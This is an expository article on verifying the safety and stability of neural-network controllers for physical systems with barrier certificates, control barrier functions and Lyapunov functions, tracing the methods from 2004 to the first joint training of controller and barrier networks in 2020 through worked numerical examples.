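# Co-training neural controllers with verified control barrier certificates

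## Barrier certificates and control barrier functions before neural networks

Co-training a neural controller with a barrier certificate is a way to build controllers whose safety a computer can prove. The controller is a neural network, a function with many numbers set by training, and it steers a physical system such as a car, a drone or a robot arm. Engineers train it alongside a second network that defines a boundary in the space of the system's possible states. If the starting states lie inside the boundary, the dangerous states lie outside, and the controlled system can never cross from inside to outside, then the system is safe for as long as it runs. A separate program checks these conditions for every state in a region of interest. In many versions, it also returns the states where a check fails, and engineers retrain the networks on those states.

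Control theorists worked out the boundary argument between the 1940s and the 2010s, for boundaries given by ordinary formulas. The neural network methods of the 2020s use its conditions almost unchanged.

### The system and its three sets

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the control input u, determines what happens next. For a car, it might hold position, heading and speed. The dynamics ẋ = f(x, u) give the state's rate of change ẋ in terms of the state and the input, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. A controller π chooses the input from the state, u = π(x). Substituting the controller into the dynamics gives the closed loop, ẋ = f(x, π(x)), in which the state alone determines how it changes. Both f and π must be locally Lipschitz, which means that nearby states produce proportionally close outputs, so that each starting state has exactly one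 trajectory.

A safety problem adds three sets of states. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) defines them in the usual way, as a domain for the analysis, an initial set where the system may start, and an unsafe set that it must never enter. The initial and unsafe sets both lie inside the domain.

Simulation cannot settle such a problem, because there are infinitely many starting states and each simulation covers only a finite time. The main alternative around 2000 was to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach from the initial set. For nonlinear systems, this set can rarely be computed exactly, and approximating it takes a lot of computation.

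### The barrier certificate

In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed a proof of safety that avoids reachable sets altogether. It needs one real-valued function of the state, B, with three properties:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
2. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. At every state of the domain where B(x) = 0, B is decreasing: ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0.

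The quantity in the third condition is the Lie derivative of B, also written Ḃ. It is the rate at which B changes as the state follows the closed-loop dynamics.

For the proof, suppose that a trajectory starts in the initial set and reaches an unsafe state without leaving the domain. B is at most 0 at the start and positive at the end, and it varies continuously, so there is a last moment at which it equals 0. B is positive right after that moment, so it cannot be decreasing at that moment. But the third condition makes it decrease there, which is a contradiction. The argument works for trajectories of any length, so the conclusion holds for all time. It also doesn't require solving the differential equation, since the conditions involve only f, π, B and the gradient of B at individual states.

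A simple example is the one-dimensional system ẋ = x + u, which moves away from zero when the input is zero. The system starts somewhere in |x| ≤ 1, and the states with |x| ≥ 2 are unsafe. The controller u = −2x gives the closed loop ẋ = −x. The function B = x² − 2.25 is at most −1.25 on the initial set and at least 1.75 on the unsafe set. It equals 0 at x = ±1.5, where Ḃ = 2x · (−x) = −4.5. All three conditions hold, so no trajectory from the initial set leaves |x| ≤ 1.5.

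A set is forward invariant if the closed loop never leaves it once inside, as with |x| ≤ 1.5 here. The idea is much older than the barrier certificate. In their survey *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), Ames, Coogan and colleagues trace it to a theorem that Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s. By this theorem, if the system is smooth and the gradient of B is nonzero wherever B = 0, the set B ≤ 0 is forward invariant exactly when Ḃ ≤ 0 everywhere on its boundary. Others rediscovered the result around 1970, and Ames, Coogan and colleagues count the barrier certificate as apparently another independent discovery.

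The 2004 theorem required only Ḃ ≤ 0 on the boundary, without the proviso about the gradient, and this condition is slightly too weak. Prajna's doctoral thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (2005), gives a counterexample. Let ẋ = 1, let the system start at or below −1, let the states from 1 upwards be unsafe, and let B = x³. B is zero only at x = 0, where its gradient is also zero, so Ḃ = 0 there and the weak condition holds. Yet a state that starts at −1 moves through 0 and reaches the unsafe set at 1. The thesis rules out such cases by adopting the strict inequality in the third condition above. Requiring a nonzero gradient on the boundary also rules them out.

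The guarantee also assumes that the trajectory stays inside the domain, since the thesis defines safety only for trajectories that have done so up to the moment in question. Suppose in the example that the domain is |x| ≤ 3 and that only the states from 2 to 3 are unsafe. Then B = x − 1.5 satisfies all three conditions but puts no limit on the left side, so the certificate does not rule out an exit at −3. If the unsafe set is instead 2 ≤ |x| ≤ 3, the system cannot reach the edge of the domain without first passing through unsafe states. To rule out exits in general, the region B ≤ 0 has to stay clear of the domain's edge, or the domain has to be one that the system cannot physically leave.

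The journal version, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007), by Prajna, Jadbabaie and George Pappas, also covers systems with random disturbances. For these systems, the certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set.

### Control barrier functions and the safety filter

A barrier certificate belongs to one finished closed loop: change the controller and the third condition has to be proved again. In 2014 Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, used a barrier in another way, to produce safe inputs. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, which appeared in its journal form in 2017, gave the theory the shape that most later work follows. They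 write the safe set as h ≥ 0. With B = −h, their condition is that at every state some admissible input u satisfies

Ḃ(x, u) ≤ −αB(x),

where α is a positive constant. (In the general definition a strictly increasing function that is zero at zero takes the place of multiplication by α.) A function B with this property is a control barrier function.

Inside the safe set B is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and B may rise. The permitted rate shrinks as the state nears the boundary and reaches zero on it, where the condition becomes Nagumo's. This is enough to keep the state in the safe set, because if Ḃ ≤ −αB at all times, then B(t) ≤ B(0)e^(−αt). For example, a B that starts at −2 can approach 0 but never reach it.

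Earlier definitions required Ḃ ≤ 0 throughout the set. This also guarantees safety, but it makes every smaller region B ≤ −c invariant, so a car that had reached the middle of its lane could never drift back towards the lane markings, even if it stayed well between them. The newer condition allows this drift and adds little restriction. If any controller keeps a closed and bounded set B ≤ 0 invariant, and the gradient of B does not vanish on the boundary, then B is a control barrier function on that set in the general sense. Outside the set, B is positive and the condition requires it to decrease, so a state that noise or a modelling error has pushed across the boundary moves back towards the set.

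The 2014 paper used a function that grows to infinity at the boundary of the safe set. A function that equals zero on the boundary has since become the usual choice, partly because it is also defined outside the safe set.

The main use of a control barrier function is as a filter at run time. Suppose the input enters the dynamics linearly, ẋ = f₀(x) + g(x)u. Then Ḃ is linear in u as well, and at any given state the condition is a single linear inequality on the input. A controller π, designed with no thought for safety, proposes an input. The filter replaces it with the nearest input that satisfies the inequality:

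minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² subject to ∇B · (f₀(x) + g(x)u) ≤ −αB(x).

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which a computer can solve at every control step. If the input is unbounded, the program has a closed-form solution.

In the one-dimensional example, take B = x² − 2.25 and α = 1, and let the proposed input always be zero. At x = 0.5, B would rise at a rate of 0.5 and the condition allows up to 2, so the filter leaves the input at zero. At x = 1, B would rise at a rate of 2 but the condition allows only 1.25, so the filter changes the input to −0.375, the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. At x = 1.5, the condition doesn't allow B to rise at all, so the filter changes the input to −1.5, which holds the state still.

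Adaptive cruise control was the first application. The car ahead is at distance D, the following car drives at speed v, and the required gap is the distance it covers in τ seconds, so B = τv − D. The same quadratic program treats the driver's chosen speed as a soft goal, with a penalty for missing it, and the gap as a hard constraint. When the car ahead is slower than the chosen speed, the two conflict, and the controller gives up the chosen speed to keep the gap.

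The filter is itself a controller, so its closed loop must be well defined. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, gave conditions under which the program's solution is Lipschitz continuous in the state. Jiang and Clark (2026), in *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions*, point out that when inputs have limits, a solution is not guaranteed to exist or to be continuous. Their sufficient condition for both is that at every state of the safe set, some input strictly inside the limits satisfies the barrier inequality with a positive margin.

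### Input limits

Actuator limits can make a valid barrier invalid. If the input in the example is limited to |u| ≤ 1.2, the controller u = −2x still outputs −3 at x = 1.5, but the actuator delivers only −1.2, so ẋ = 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. The state is still growing at the boundary, and Ḃ is +0.9 instead of −4.5. Changing the controller does not help, because −1.2 is already the strongest available push. The quadratic program therefore has no solution there.

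The boundary has to move inward, because beyond |x| = 1.2 the actuator is too weak to stop |x| from growing. Closer in, it can push the state back toward zero. With the boundary at 1.1, so that B = x² − 1.21, the limited controller gives ẋ = −0.1 and Ḃ = −0.22 at x = 1.1. The initial states still lie inside, and the proof holds again. Any boundary from 1 up to, but not including, 1.2 would work. With an input limit of 0.9, no boundary would work, because a system that started at x = 1 would diverge under any controller.

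Whether a barrier exists also depends on the controller. Under the gentler controller u = −0.5x, the closed loop is ẋ = 0.5x, every nonzero state grows in magnitude, and no function B can certify it. Fixing either the controller or the barrier first may therefore rule out a valid choice of the other. This is easy to see in one dimension but not in a nonlinear system with six state variables, which is the practical reason for searching for the controller and barrier together.

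One remedy was to start from a known emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve. The barrier value B of a state is then the worst value the safety constraint takes during the manoeuvre from that state. Ames and colleagues show in their 2019 survey that, under mild conditions, this gives a control barrier function that respects the input limits. However, unless there is a formula for the manoeuvre's outcome, each evaluation of B requires a simulation, and the gradient of B, which the filter also needs, takes more computation as the number of state variables rises.

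### A named controller, or only some safe input

The term "verified neural barrier" is used for two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is about a specific controller network π, which appears in the third condition, and its proof covers the closed loop that π produces. The second is the control barrier function claim that, at each state, some admissible input keeps the system safe. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, verify barriers of the second kind for inputs with upper and lower limits.

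Checking the second claim involves a search over inputs at every state. This search is simple when the inputs enter the dynamics linearly and have independent limits, because the best choice sets each input to one of its limits, according to the sign of its effect on B. In the example, the lowest achievable Ḃ is 2x² − 2.4|x|, which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1.2 and positive for |x| > 1.2.

The two proofs differ more in what they guarantee than in their formulas. If the proof covers an explicit controller, the certified network can run as it is. If it shows only that a suitable input exists, something else must choose that input, usually the quadratic program. Safety in operation then also depends on that program having a solution at every step and on the resulting controller being continuous. The advantage is that a single control barrier function can be used with any number of controllers,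 including ones trained later for other tasks.

### Sum-of-squares synthesis

For most of the time before neural networks, the standard way to find B was by computer algebra and convex optimisation. The method relies on the fact that a sum of squares of polynomials is never negative. Testing whether an arbitrary polynomial is non-negative is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. But a polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals ZᵀQZ for some matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues, where Z is a list of monomials such as 1, x₁, x₁x₂. Semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation, can find such a Q efficiently. Some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares, so the method can miss a barrier that exists.

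The method uses multipliers to restrict a condition to a set. In the example, the initial set is where 1 − x² ≥ 0. Since −B = 2.25 − x² = 1.25 + 1 · (1 − x²), and both 1.25 and the multiplier 1 are squares, −B cannot be negative on that set. Similarly, B = 1.75 + 1 · (x² − 4) cannot be negative on the unsafe set, where x² − 4 ≥ 0. Finally, −Ḃ = 2x² is already a square. These three identities prove safety and can be checked by hand.

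Prajna applied the method to a system with two state variables, ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂. The initial set is a disc of radius 0.5 around (1.5, 0), and the unsafe set is a disc of radius 0.4 around (−1, −1). The initial disc contains an unstable equilibrium at (√3, 0), near which trajectories can linger for as long as one likes, so computing reachable states up to any finite time cannot settle the question exactly. The optimiser found a barrier of degree four:

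B = −13 + 7x₁² + 16x₂² − 6x₁²x₂² − (7/6)x₁⁴ − 3x₁x₂³ + 12x₁x₂ − 4x₁³x₂.

The barrier function is about −3.2 at the centre of the initial disc and about 7.8 at the centre of the unsafe disc. A six-by-six matrix Q proves that the function never increases along any trajectory.

Requiring Ḃ ≤ 0 over the whole domain is stronger than necessary, but it ensures that the average of two valid barriers is also a valid barrier. The valid barriers then form a convex set, which an optimiser can search directly. The weaker condition, which applies only on the boundary, loses this advantage because it multiplies unknown coefficients of B by unknown coefficients of the multipliers. The usual workaround is to fix one group of coefficients, solve for the other, and alternate. On a switching system with three continuous variables, Prajna's first pass proved safety for disturbances up to 0.005, the second for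 0.625, and the third for the required 1. Such alternation may also stop at a poor solution. The closest precursor to joint training extends the alternation to the controller, computing a barrier for a polynomial controller, then a better controller for that barrier, and so on.

The approach handled some sizeable problems, including a model of a NASA life support system with ten continuous variables and six discrete modes. For a fixed degree, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but raising the degree adds a lot of computation. In ten variables, a general polynomial of degree four needs 66 monomials in Z, and one of degree eight needs 1,001.

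The larger restriction is that the dynamics, the controller and the barrier must all be polynomial. Otherwise, someone has to rewrite them in polynomial form, or approximate them with polynomials and cover the error with an added disturbance. Neural networks with the usual building blocks are not polynomial. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adds that sum-of-squares tools make little use of the parallel hardware on which neural networks run.

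### What a neural network brings

A feed-forward neural network passes its input through layers in sequence. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each component of the result. The last layer usually omits the activation. Common activation functions are the ReLU, defined as max(0, z), and the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Without activations, the layers would be equivalent to a single linear map.

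The limited controller of the example is already a small network. With two ReLU units in one hidden layer,

u = ReLU(−2x + 1.2) − ReLU(−2x − 1.2) − 1.2,

which equals −2x as long as that lies between −1.2 and 1.2, and otherwise stays at the nearer limit. A ReLU has a kink where its argument is zero. A controller can live with kinks, because it is still Lipschitz continuous. A barrier needs a gradient, so designers often give the barrier network a smooth activation function instead.

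Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise a loss, which measures how badly the network does on a set of sample inputs. The optimiser uses the gradient of the loss to find small changes that reduce it, and repeats this many times. For a condition like B ≤ 0 on the initial set, the loss is the penalty max(0, B(x)) summed over sampled initial states. For example, if B = x² − c and the adjustable parameter c is 0.8, the sample x = 1 contributes a penalty of 0.2. A few gradient steps increase c to 1, where this penalty is zero. The loss reaches zero once B ≤ 0 at every sampled state, but it does not include the states between samples.

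## 2019: Neural Lyapunov control, and how proving safety differs from proving stability

Most later work copied a scheme that uses a solver to check the states between the samples. The scheme came from research on stability, the property of settling at a chosen state. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, first presented in 2019, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) trained a controller together with a neural network used to prove the controller stable. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits them with popularising the idea. Barrier training borrowed the scheme but has to prove different conditions.

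### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

An equilibrium is a state at which the closed loop stands still. It is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it. With the equilibrium placed at the origin, a Lyapunov function V proves this on a region around it if

1. V(0) = 0,
2. V(x) > 0 at every other state of the region, and
3. V̇(x) < 0 at every other state of the region, where V̇ is the Lie derivative.

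V acts like an energy that the system loses until none is left. For ẋ = −x, V = x² qualifies because V̇ = −2x² is negative whenever x ≠ 0.

The region of attraction is the set of states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. A region where the three conditions hold may extend outside it, because a trajectory can leave that region while V is still falling. The usual remedy is to take a set V ≤ c that lies entirely inside the region where the conditions hold. V cannot increase along a trajectory that starts in this set, so the trajectory stays there and converges.

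Such a set is forward invariant. If it also contains all initial states and no unsafe ones, then B = V − c is a barrier certificate. The Lyapunov conditions alone do not prove safety. For example, if the states from 0.4 to 0.6 are unsafe, a trajectory of ẋ = −x that starts at 1 converges to 0 but passes through them.

### Training against a solver

Chang and colleagues measured the violation of the three conditions on N sampled states with a loss that they called the Lyapunov risk:

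L = (1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V̇(xᵢ))] + V(0)².

V̇ depends on both V and the controller, so gradient descent on this one number adjusts both. V was a network with hyperbolic tangent activations, and the controller was almost always a linear function of the state. Hongkai Dai and colleagues pointed out the controller's linearity in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), where they used neural networks for both V and the controller.

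Gradient descent rarely found a good controller from random starting values, so Chang and colleagues initialized the controller with the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear controller computed from a linear approximation of the dynamics at the equilibrium. V could start from random values.

Every true Lyapunov function brings the loss to zero, but so does V = 0, which proves nothing. The solver has to catch such failures, along with violations between the samples. After each round of training, the SMT solver dReal searches the whole region for a state that satisfies

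‖x‖ ≥ r and (V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0),

where r is the radius of a small ball around the origin that the check leaves out. If dReal reports that no such state exists, the conditions hold everywhere else in the region. Otherwise it returns a state, possibly one that only comes close to a violation, and this state joins the training samples. The loop repeats until the search comes back empty.

The method succeeded on four systems: an inverted pendulum, a wheeled vehicle following a circular path, a ducted fan that models an aircraft hovering to land, and a balancing robot with two links. Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300 to 600 per cent larger than those of LQR. For the pendulum, V satisfied the conditions on a disc of radius 6, while sum-of-squares programming found an elliptical region with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. The disc and the ellipse are not quite comparable, since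 the certified region is only the largest level set of V that fits inside the disc.

Learning took most of the computing time. The two-link robot has four state variables to the pendulum's two, and it took about 235 times as much learning time and about 760 times as much solver time. The ducted fan has six state variables but took less of both than the robot, so the number of variables alone does not determine computing time. To avoid numerical problems in dReal, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions for the fan and the linked robots once training had converged, so the proofs for these systems are correspondingly weaker.

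The scheme is still in use. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark in which verifiers check a jointly trained controller and Lyapunov function for a planar quadrotor. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, report that joint training from random starting values still often fails to converge. They first train the controller to imitate LQR, then train V for that controller, and finally train the two together.

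They also compared networks that satisfy the first two conditions by construction, which leaves only the decrease to verify. One design sets V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where the network G scales the distance between any two states by a factor of 0.5 to 2. On the pendulum, the verifier accepted this design's first candidate in all five runs, and the certified region had an average area of 132. An ordinary network needed 5.4 rounds on average, and its certified region had an area of 40.

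The limits on how G stretches space seem to matter more than guaranteed positivity, since they keep the level sets of V from becoming long and thin. When Ledesma Martin and Pauli made an ordinary network positive with a ReLU and a small multiple of the distance from the origin, it did worse than the plain one, with 9.4 rounds and an area of 25, so positivity does not explain the gap. A plain quadratic V, with no network, reached an area of 60. On a path-tracking task, the quadratic certified the largest region on average once they extended the check beyond the training domain.

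### The two certificates side by side

*A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) defines both certificates for continuous-time systems, and its barrier follows the same sign convention as the one used here.

| | Lyapunov function V | Barrier certificate B |
|---|---|---|
| Given in advance | One equilibrium | An initial set and an unsafe set |
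| Values | 0 at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere | At most 0 on the initial set, positive on the unsafe set |
| Rate of change | V̇ < 0 throughout the region, except at the equilibrium | Ḃ < 0 where B = 0, or the relaxed Ḃ ≤ −αB wherever B ≤ 0 |
| Conclusion | The state converges to the equilibrium | The state never enters the unsafe set |

In the running example, suppose training leaves the controller with a small offset, u = −2x + 0.5, so that the closed loop is ẋ = −x + 0.5. The barrier B = x² − 2.25 still proves safety, because Ḃ = 2x(−x + 0.5) equals −3 at x = 1.5 and −6 at x = −1.5. But V = x² no longer proves stability, because it rises at a rate of 0.125 at x = 0.25, and the state settles at 0.5 instead of 0.

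B differs from V only by a constant, so it rises at the same rate at that point. This does no harm, because the relaxed condition with α = 1 would allow a rate of up to 2.19 there.

The function V = (x − 0.5)² proves convergence, but to the wrong state, and using it requires knowing where the equilibrium has moved. Each training step can move the equilibrium again, so a stability proof requires the controller to produce the right output at the target. The barrier certificate requires only that the motion at the boundary points inward.

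### What this means for training and checking

A checker has difficulty confirming that V̇ is negative near the equilibrium, because V̇ tends to zero there. For ẋ = −x with V = x², V̇ is −0.000002 at x = 0.001, and a checker whose error exceeds 0.000002 cannot confirm the sign. Chang and colleagues therefore excluded a small ball around the equilibrium from the check. They describe disturbances inside it as physically insignificant. That description is generous for the pendulum, because its ball has a radius of 0.2 and so includes tilts of up to about 11 degrees when the pendulum is at rest.

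The omission also weakens the conclusion, because the state might settle away from the target inside the ball or circle it forever. Ledesma Martin and Pauli state that such a check does not establish asymptotic stability. Li and colleagues give a weaker theorem. If V decreases fast enough wherever it lies between c₁ and c₂, and the motion never points out of the box under study, then every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ reaches V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also allows violations within a cutoff region around the origin.

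A separate argument can cover the region close to the equilibrium, where the closed loop behaves almost like a linear system. A linear system is stable if all the eigenvalues of its matrix have negative real parts. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) combines this test with dReal for a magnet that holds an iron ball in the air. dReal verified the conditions away from the equilibrium, and the largest real part of the eigenvalues was −7.48, so the system also passed the linear test.

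A barrier certificate avoids the problem. No equilibrium can lie on its boundary, because Ḃ would be zero there and the strict condition would fail. If the boundary is closed and bounded, the maximum of Ḃ on it is negative, which a sufficiently precise checker can confirm. The relaxed condition also holds with a margin at an equilibrium inside the set, where Ḃ is zero and −αB is positive.

The boundary is also hard to train on because it moves whenever the barrier network changes. A random sample almost never lands exactly on it, so Edwards and colleagues penalise Ḃ in a thin band where |B| is below some small value. For B = x² − 2.25, only about 2 in 100 samples drawn evenly from |x| ≤ 3 fall in the band |B| ≤ 0.1. If a few training steps change B to x² − 1.44, the boundary moves from 1.5 to 1.2, and none of those samples are in the new band. Training can also make B so steep that the band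 contains no samples, and the penalty then vanishes whatever the controller does.

The relaxed condition removes this weakness because every sample with B ≤ 0 contributes, which in the example is half of all samples. But the controller then has to satisfy an inequality throughout the set, and someone has to choose α.

Barrier training can also end with a network that labels every state unsafe. The function B = 1 trivially meets two of the three conditions, because it is positive on the unsafe set and has no boundary. Only the condition on the initial set rules it out. If that condition carries little weight in the loss, or if few samples come from the initial set, training drifts towards B = 1. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, warn of this for a related certificate and add samples from the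 starting region. Lyapunov training has the same problem with V = 0, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli guard against it by penalising any V that does not grow with distance from the origin.

Finally, a controller can be safe without completing its task. In the running example, u = −x gives ẋ = 0, so the system never moves, yet B = x² − 2.25 still passes the relaxed condition. In Mandal and colleagues' simulations of a spacecraft, one small controller obeyed the speed limit in every run but docked in only 10 per cent of them. For tasks with a destination, Edwards and colleagues found that the certificate loss alone did not guide the controller reliably, so they added a term that favours motion towards the origin.

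### Discrete time

Many controllers act in steps, with a computer reading the state, setting the input and waiting for the next reading. The dynamics are then a map from one state to the next, x⁺ = f(x, π(x)). The boundary argument no longer holds, because a trajectory can jump over the boundary instead of having to cross it as it would in continuous time.

Suppose the barrier is B = x² − 2.25 as before, and the closed loop sends every state with |x| ≤ 1.2 to 3x and every other state to 0. This loop passes a check at the boundary |x| = 1.5, because both boundary states go to 0, where B = −2.25. But the initial state x = 1 goes to 3, well inside the unsafe set. A continuous map that drops steeply from 3.6 to 0 as x goes from 1.2 to 1.3 has the same problem, and a neural network can easily represent such a map.

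The discrete condition therefore requires B(x⁺) ≤ 0 at every state in the set where B(x) ≤ 0. The counterpart of the relaxed condition is B(x⁺) ≤ (1 − γ)B(x) for a constant γ between 0 and 1. Inside the set, this lets B move at most a fraction γ of the way to zero in one step.

Lyapunov functions need a similar precaution. Even if V decreases from every state in a checked region, one step can take the system to an unchecked state outside it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore surround the region with a margin wide enough to contain every outside state that one step can reach. They find the smallest value of V in the margin and certify only level sets below that value. A step from one of these sets out of the region would have to raise V, which the decrease condition rules out.

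In discrete time, the certificate conditions compare two values of the function and involve no gradient, so the certificate can be a ReLU network. However, the checker has to analyze that network at both x and x⁺, with the controller and the dynamics in between. The proof also covers only the states at the time steps. If the discrete-time map approximates continuous motion, as in Ledesma Martin and Pauli's models with steps of 0.05 seconds, the proof does not cover the approximation error.

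### Lyapunov-barrier functions

Most tasks need both safety and stability, and the simplest way to prove both is to find one certificate for each. Edwards and colleagues do this when the system must converge to an equilibrium while avoiding an unsafe set, because two functions are easier to train than one that proves both properties.

In the offset example, V = (x − 0.5)² proves convergence to 0.5 from everywhere, but none of its level sets can serve as a barrier, because they are intervals centred on 0.5 and any that contains the initial state −1 extends at least to 2, which is unsafe. B = x² − 2.25 proves safety but not convergence. A single function that proves both must be asymmetric about 0.5. For example, let W equal (x − 0.5)² to the left of 0.5 and twice that to the right. W still decreases along trajectories everywhere except at 0.5, and the set W ≤ 3 runs from about −1.23 to 1.72,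 so it contains all initial states and no unsafe ones.

W is a simple case of a Lyapunov-barrier function. Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2025) define the control version in *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability*. In their definition, the function is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, the safe set is exactly the set where the function is at most 1, and at every state other than the target some input makes the function decrease. The example's W must be divided by 3 to fit this scale. A 2016 definition had conditions that only very special safe sets can meet.

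Quartz and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a single function of this kind exists exactly when a strictly compatible pair of functions does. A control Lyapunov function V and a control barrier function B are strictly compatible if at every state other than the target some input makes V decrease, and at every boundary state some input makes both V and B decrease.

One such case is a safe region that surrounds a pillar. W equals 1 at the pillar's edge and at the outer boundary and is lower in between, so it has a saddle point somewhere around the pillar. The gradient is zero there, so no input can make W decrease.

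The theorem of Quartz and colleagues allows inputs of any size. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (Liu, 2025) adds limits on the input and turns the conditions into formulas that dReal can check. The barrier condition applies only on the boundary of the set, while the Lyapunov condition applies throughout it. Each condition is easy to write down because it involves a single inequality on the input.

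Compatibility is harder because one input has to satisfy two inequalities and the limits at once. Liu uses a version of Farkas' lemma, a classical result on linear inequalities. By this lemma, no suitable input exists exactly when some non-negative weights combine the inequalities into a contradiction. The solver can then search for a state and a set of weights instead of reasoning about every possible input.

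If the pair passes, a formula joins the two functions into one:

W = (1 − b)V + b(1 + B).

Here b rises smoothly from 0 to 1 across a thin band just inside the boundary, so W equals V deep inside the set and 1 + B on its edge. To see that W can always decrease, differentiate it:

Ẇ = (1 − b)V̇ + bḂ + ḃ(1 + B − V).

In the band, a compatible input makes V̇ and Ḃ negative. Since b rises with B, ḃ is at most zero, and Liu scales V down so that 1 + B − V is not negative there. No term is positive and the first two have a negative sum, so the total is negative. Liu and Maxwell Fitzsimmons had developed this construction for the case without input limits in *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025).

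Liu tested the method on a toy system with two state variables and a power converter with three, and obtained less conservative certified regions than sum-of-squares designs. dReal took 0.07 and 0.05 seconds to verify the barriers, but 166 and 75 seconds to verify compatibility, where the weights act as additional variables. Near the target, Liu replaced the solver's check with a proof for a linear controller that stays within the input limits. V is quadratic and B is a smooth combination of the given constraints, so none of the certificates is a neural network. A known formula computes the control input from W.

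### Reach-while-avoid certificates

Many tasks end when the system arrives somewhere, and convergence to an exact point is more than they need. In a reach-while-avoid task, the system has to enter a goal set in finite time without first entering the unsafe set. For discrete-time systems, Mandal and colleagues define a certificate V with two thresholds, β < α, and a minimum decrease ε > 0. (This α is a value of V and not the rate in the barrier condition.)

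1. V(x) ≤ β at every initial state.
2. V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state.
3. V(x) − V(x⁺) ≥ ε at every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ β.

V starts at or below β and falls with every step until the system reaches the goal, so it cannot climb to α on the way. If V also has a lower bound, it can fall by ε only a limited number of times, so the system must reach the goal. The limit on the number of steps can be very loose. Mandal and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷, which allows ten million steps if V can fall only from 1 to 0.

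The difference from a Lyapunov function is in the third condition, where the required decrease is a fixed amount that does not shrink to zero. This is possible because the goal set covers the states around the equilibrium where V would level off, so the checker does not have to check them.

In Edwards and colleagues' continuous-time version, V must fall at a rate of at least some γ > 0. The lopsided W from above is such a certificate for the goal set 0.4 ≤ x ≤ 0.6. W falls at a rate of at least 0.02 outside the goal and is at most 2.25 on the initial set, so the system reaches the goal within about 112 units of time, though the slowest initial state takes only 2.7.

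The guarantee ends when the system reaches the goal set. V may rise inside that set, so the system may leave it and even enter the unsafe set. To rule this out, Edwards and colleagues add an ordinary barrier certificate around the goal set. For this certificate, the goal set is the initial set and the edge of a larger final set is unsafe, so once the system reaches the goal set, it stays in the final set.

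## 2020: The first joint training of a controller and a barrier network

In 2020 two groups trained a controller together with a neural barrier function. In June, *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) did this with linear controllers, but did not rigorously prove the barrier conditions. In September, Zhao and colleagues also used a neural network for the controller, and proved the barrier conditions with a solver for all five systems they tried. *Neural Lyapunov Control* had done something similar for stability a year earlier. A survey of the approach, *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), contrasts the joint search with ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds a controller by trial and error but produces no certificate.

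### A barrier network for a fixed system

Most of the method's components came from *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates Using Neural Networks*, a paper that four of the five authors had presented in April 2020. In it, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues took the closed loop as given and trained only the barrier. To their knowledge, they were the first to use a neural network as a barrier certificate.

A network with five hidden neurons was enough for Prajna's system with two state variables, for which sum-of-squares programming had found a polynomial barrier of degree four. A network with ten hidden neurons succeeded on a polynomial system where semidefinite programming had failed with barriers of degree six and the paper's own attempt with degree eight had also failed. Part of the advantage comes from using a weaker barrier condition, which applies only where B = 0. Network training loses nothing by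 using this condition because it isn't convex anyway.

They also verified an aircraft with three state variables that steers around an obstacle. A person had designed the steering law, and the network was used only to certify it. The joint method makes the controller trainable too.

### Two small networks and a grid of samples

In the joint method, the controller π has one hidden layer of five ReLU neurons, and the barrier B has one hidden layer of ten. For a system with two state variables and one input, the controller has 21 trainable parameters and the barrier has 41. Both networks start from random values, with no initial guess from a classical controller such as LQR.

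The barrier's neurons use a smoothed ReLU that the group calls Bent-ReLU:

a(z) = 0.5z + √(0.25z² + 0.0001).

This activation function equals 0.01 at z = 0, where the ReLU equals 0, and the two are almost the same away from zero. The activation's slope rises smoothly from 0 to 1 instead of jumping as the ReLU's does. Its similarity to the ReLU, which is made of two straight lines, matters later, when a solver has to analyze the network.

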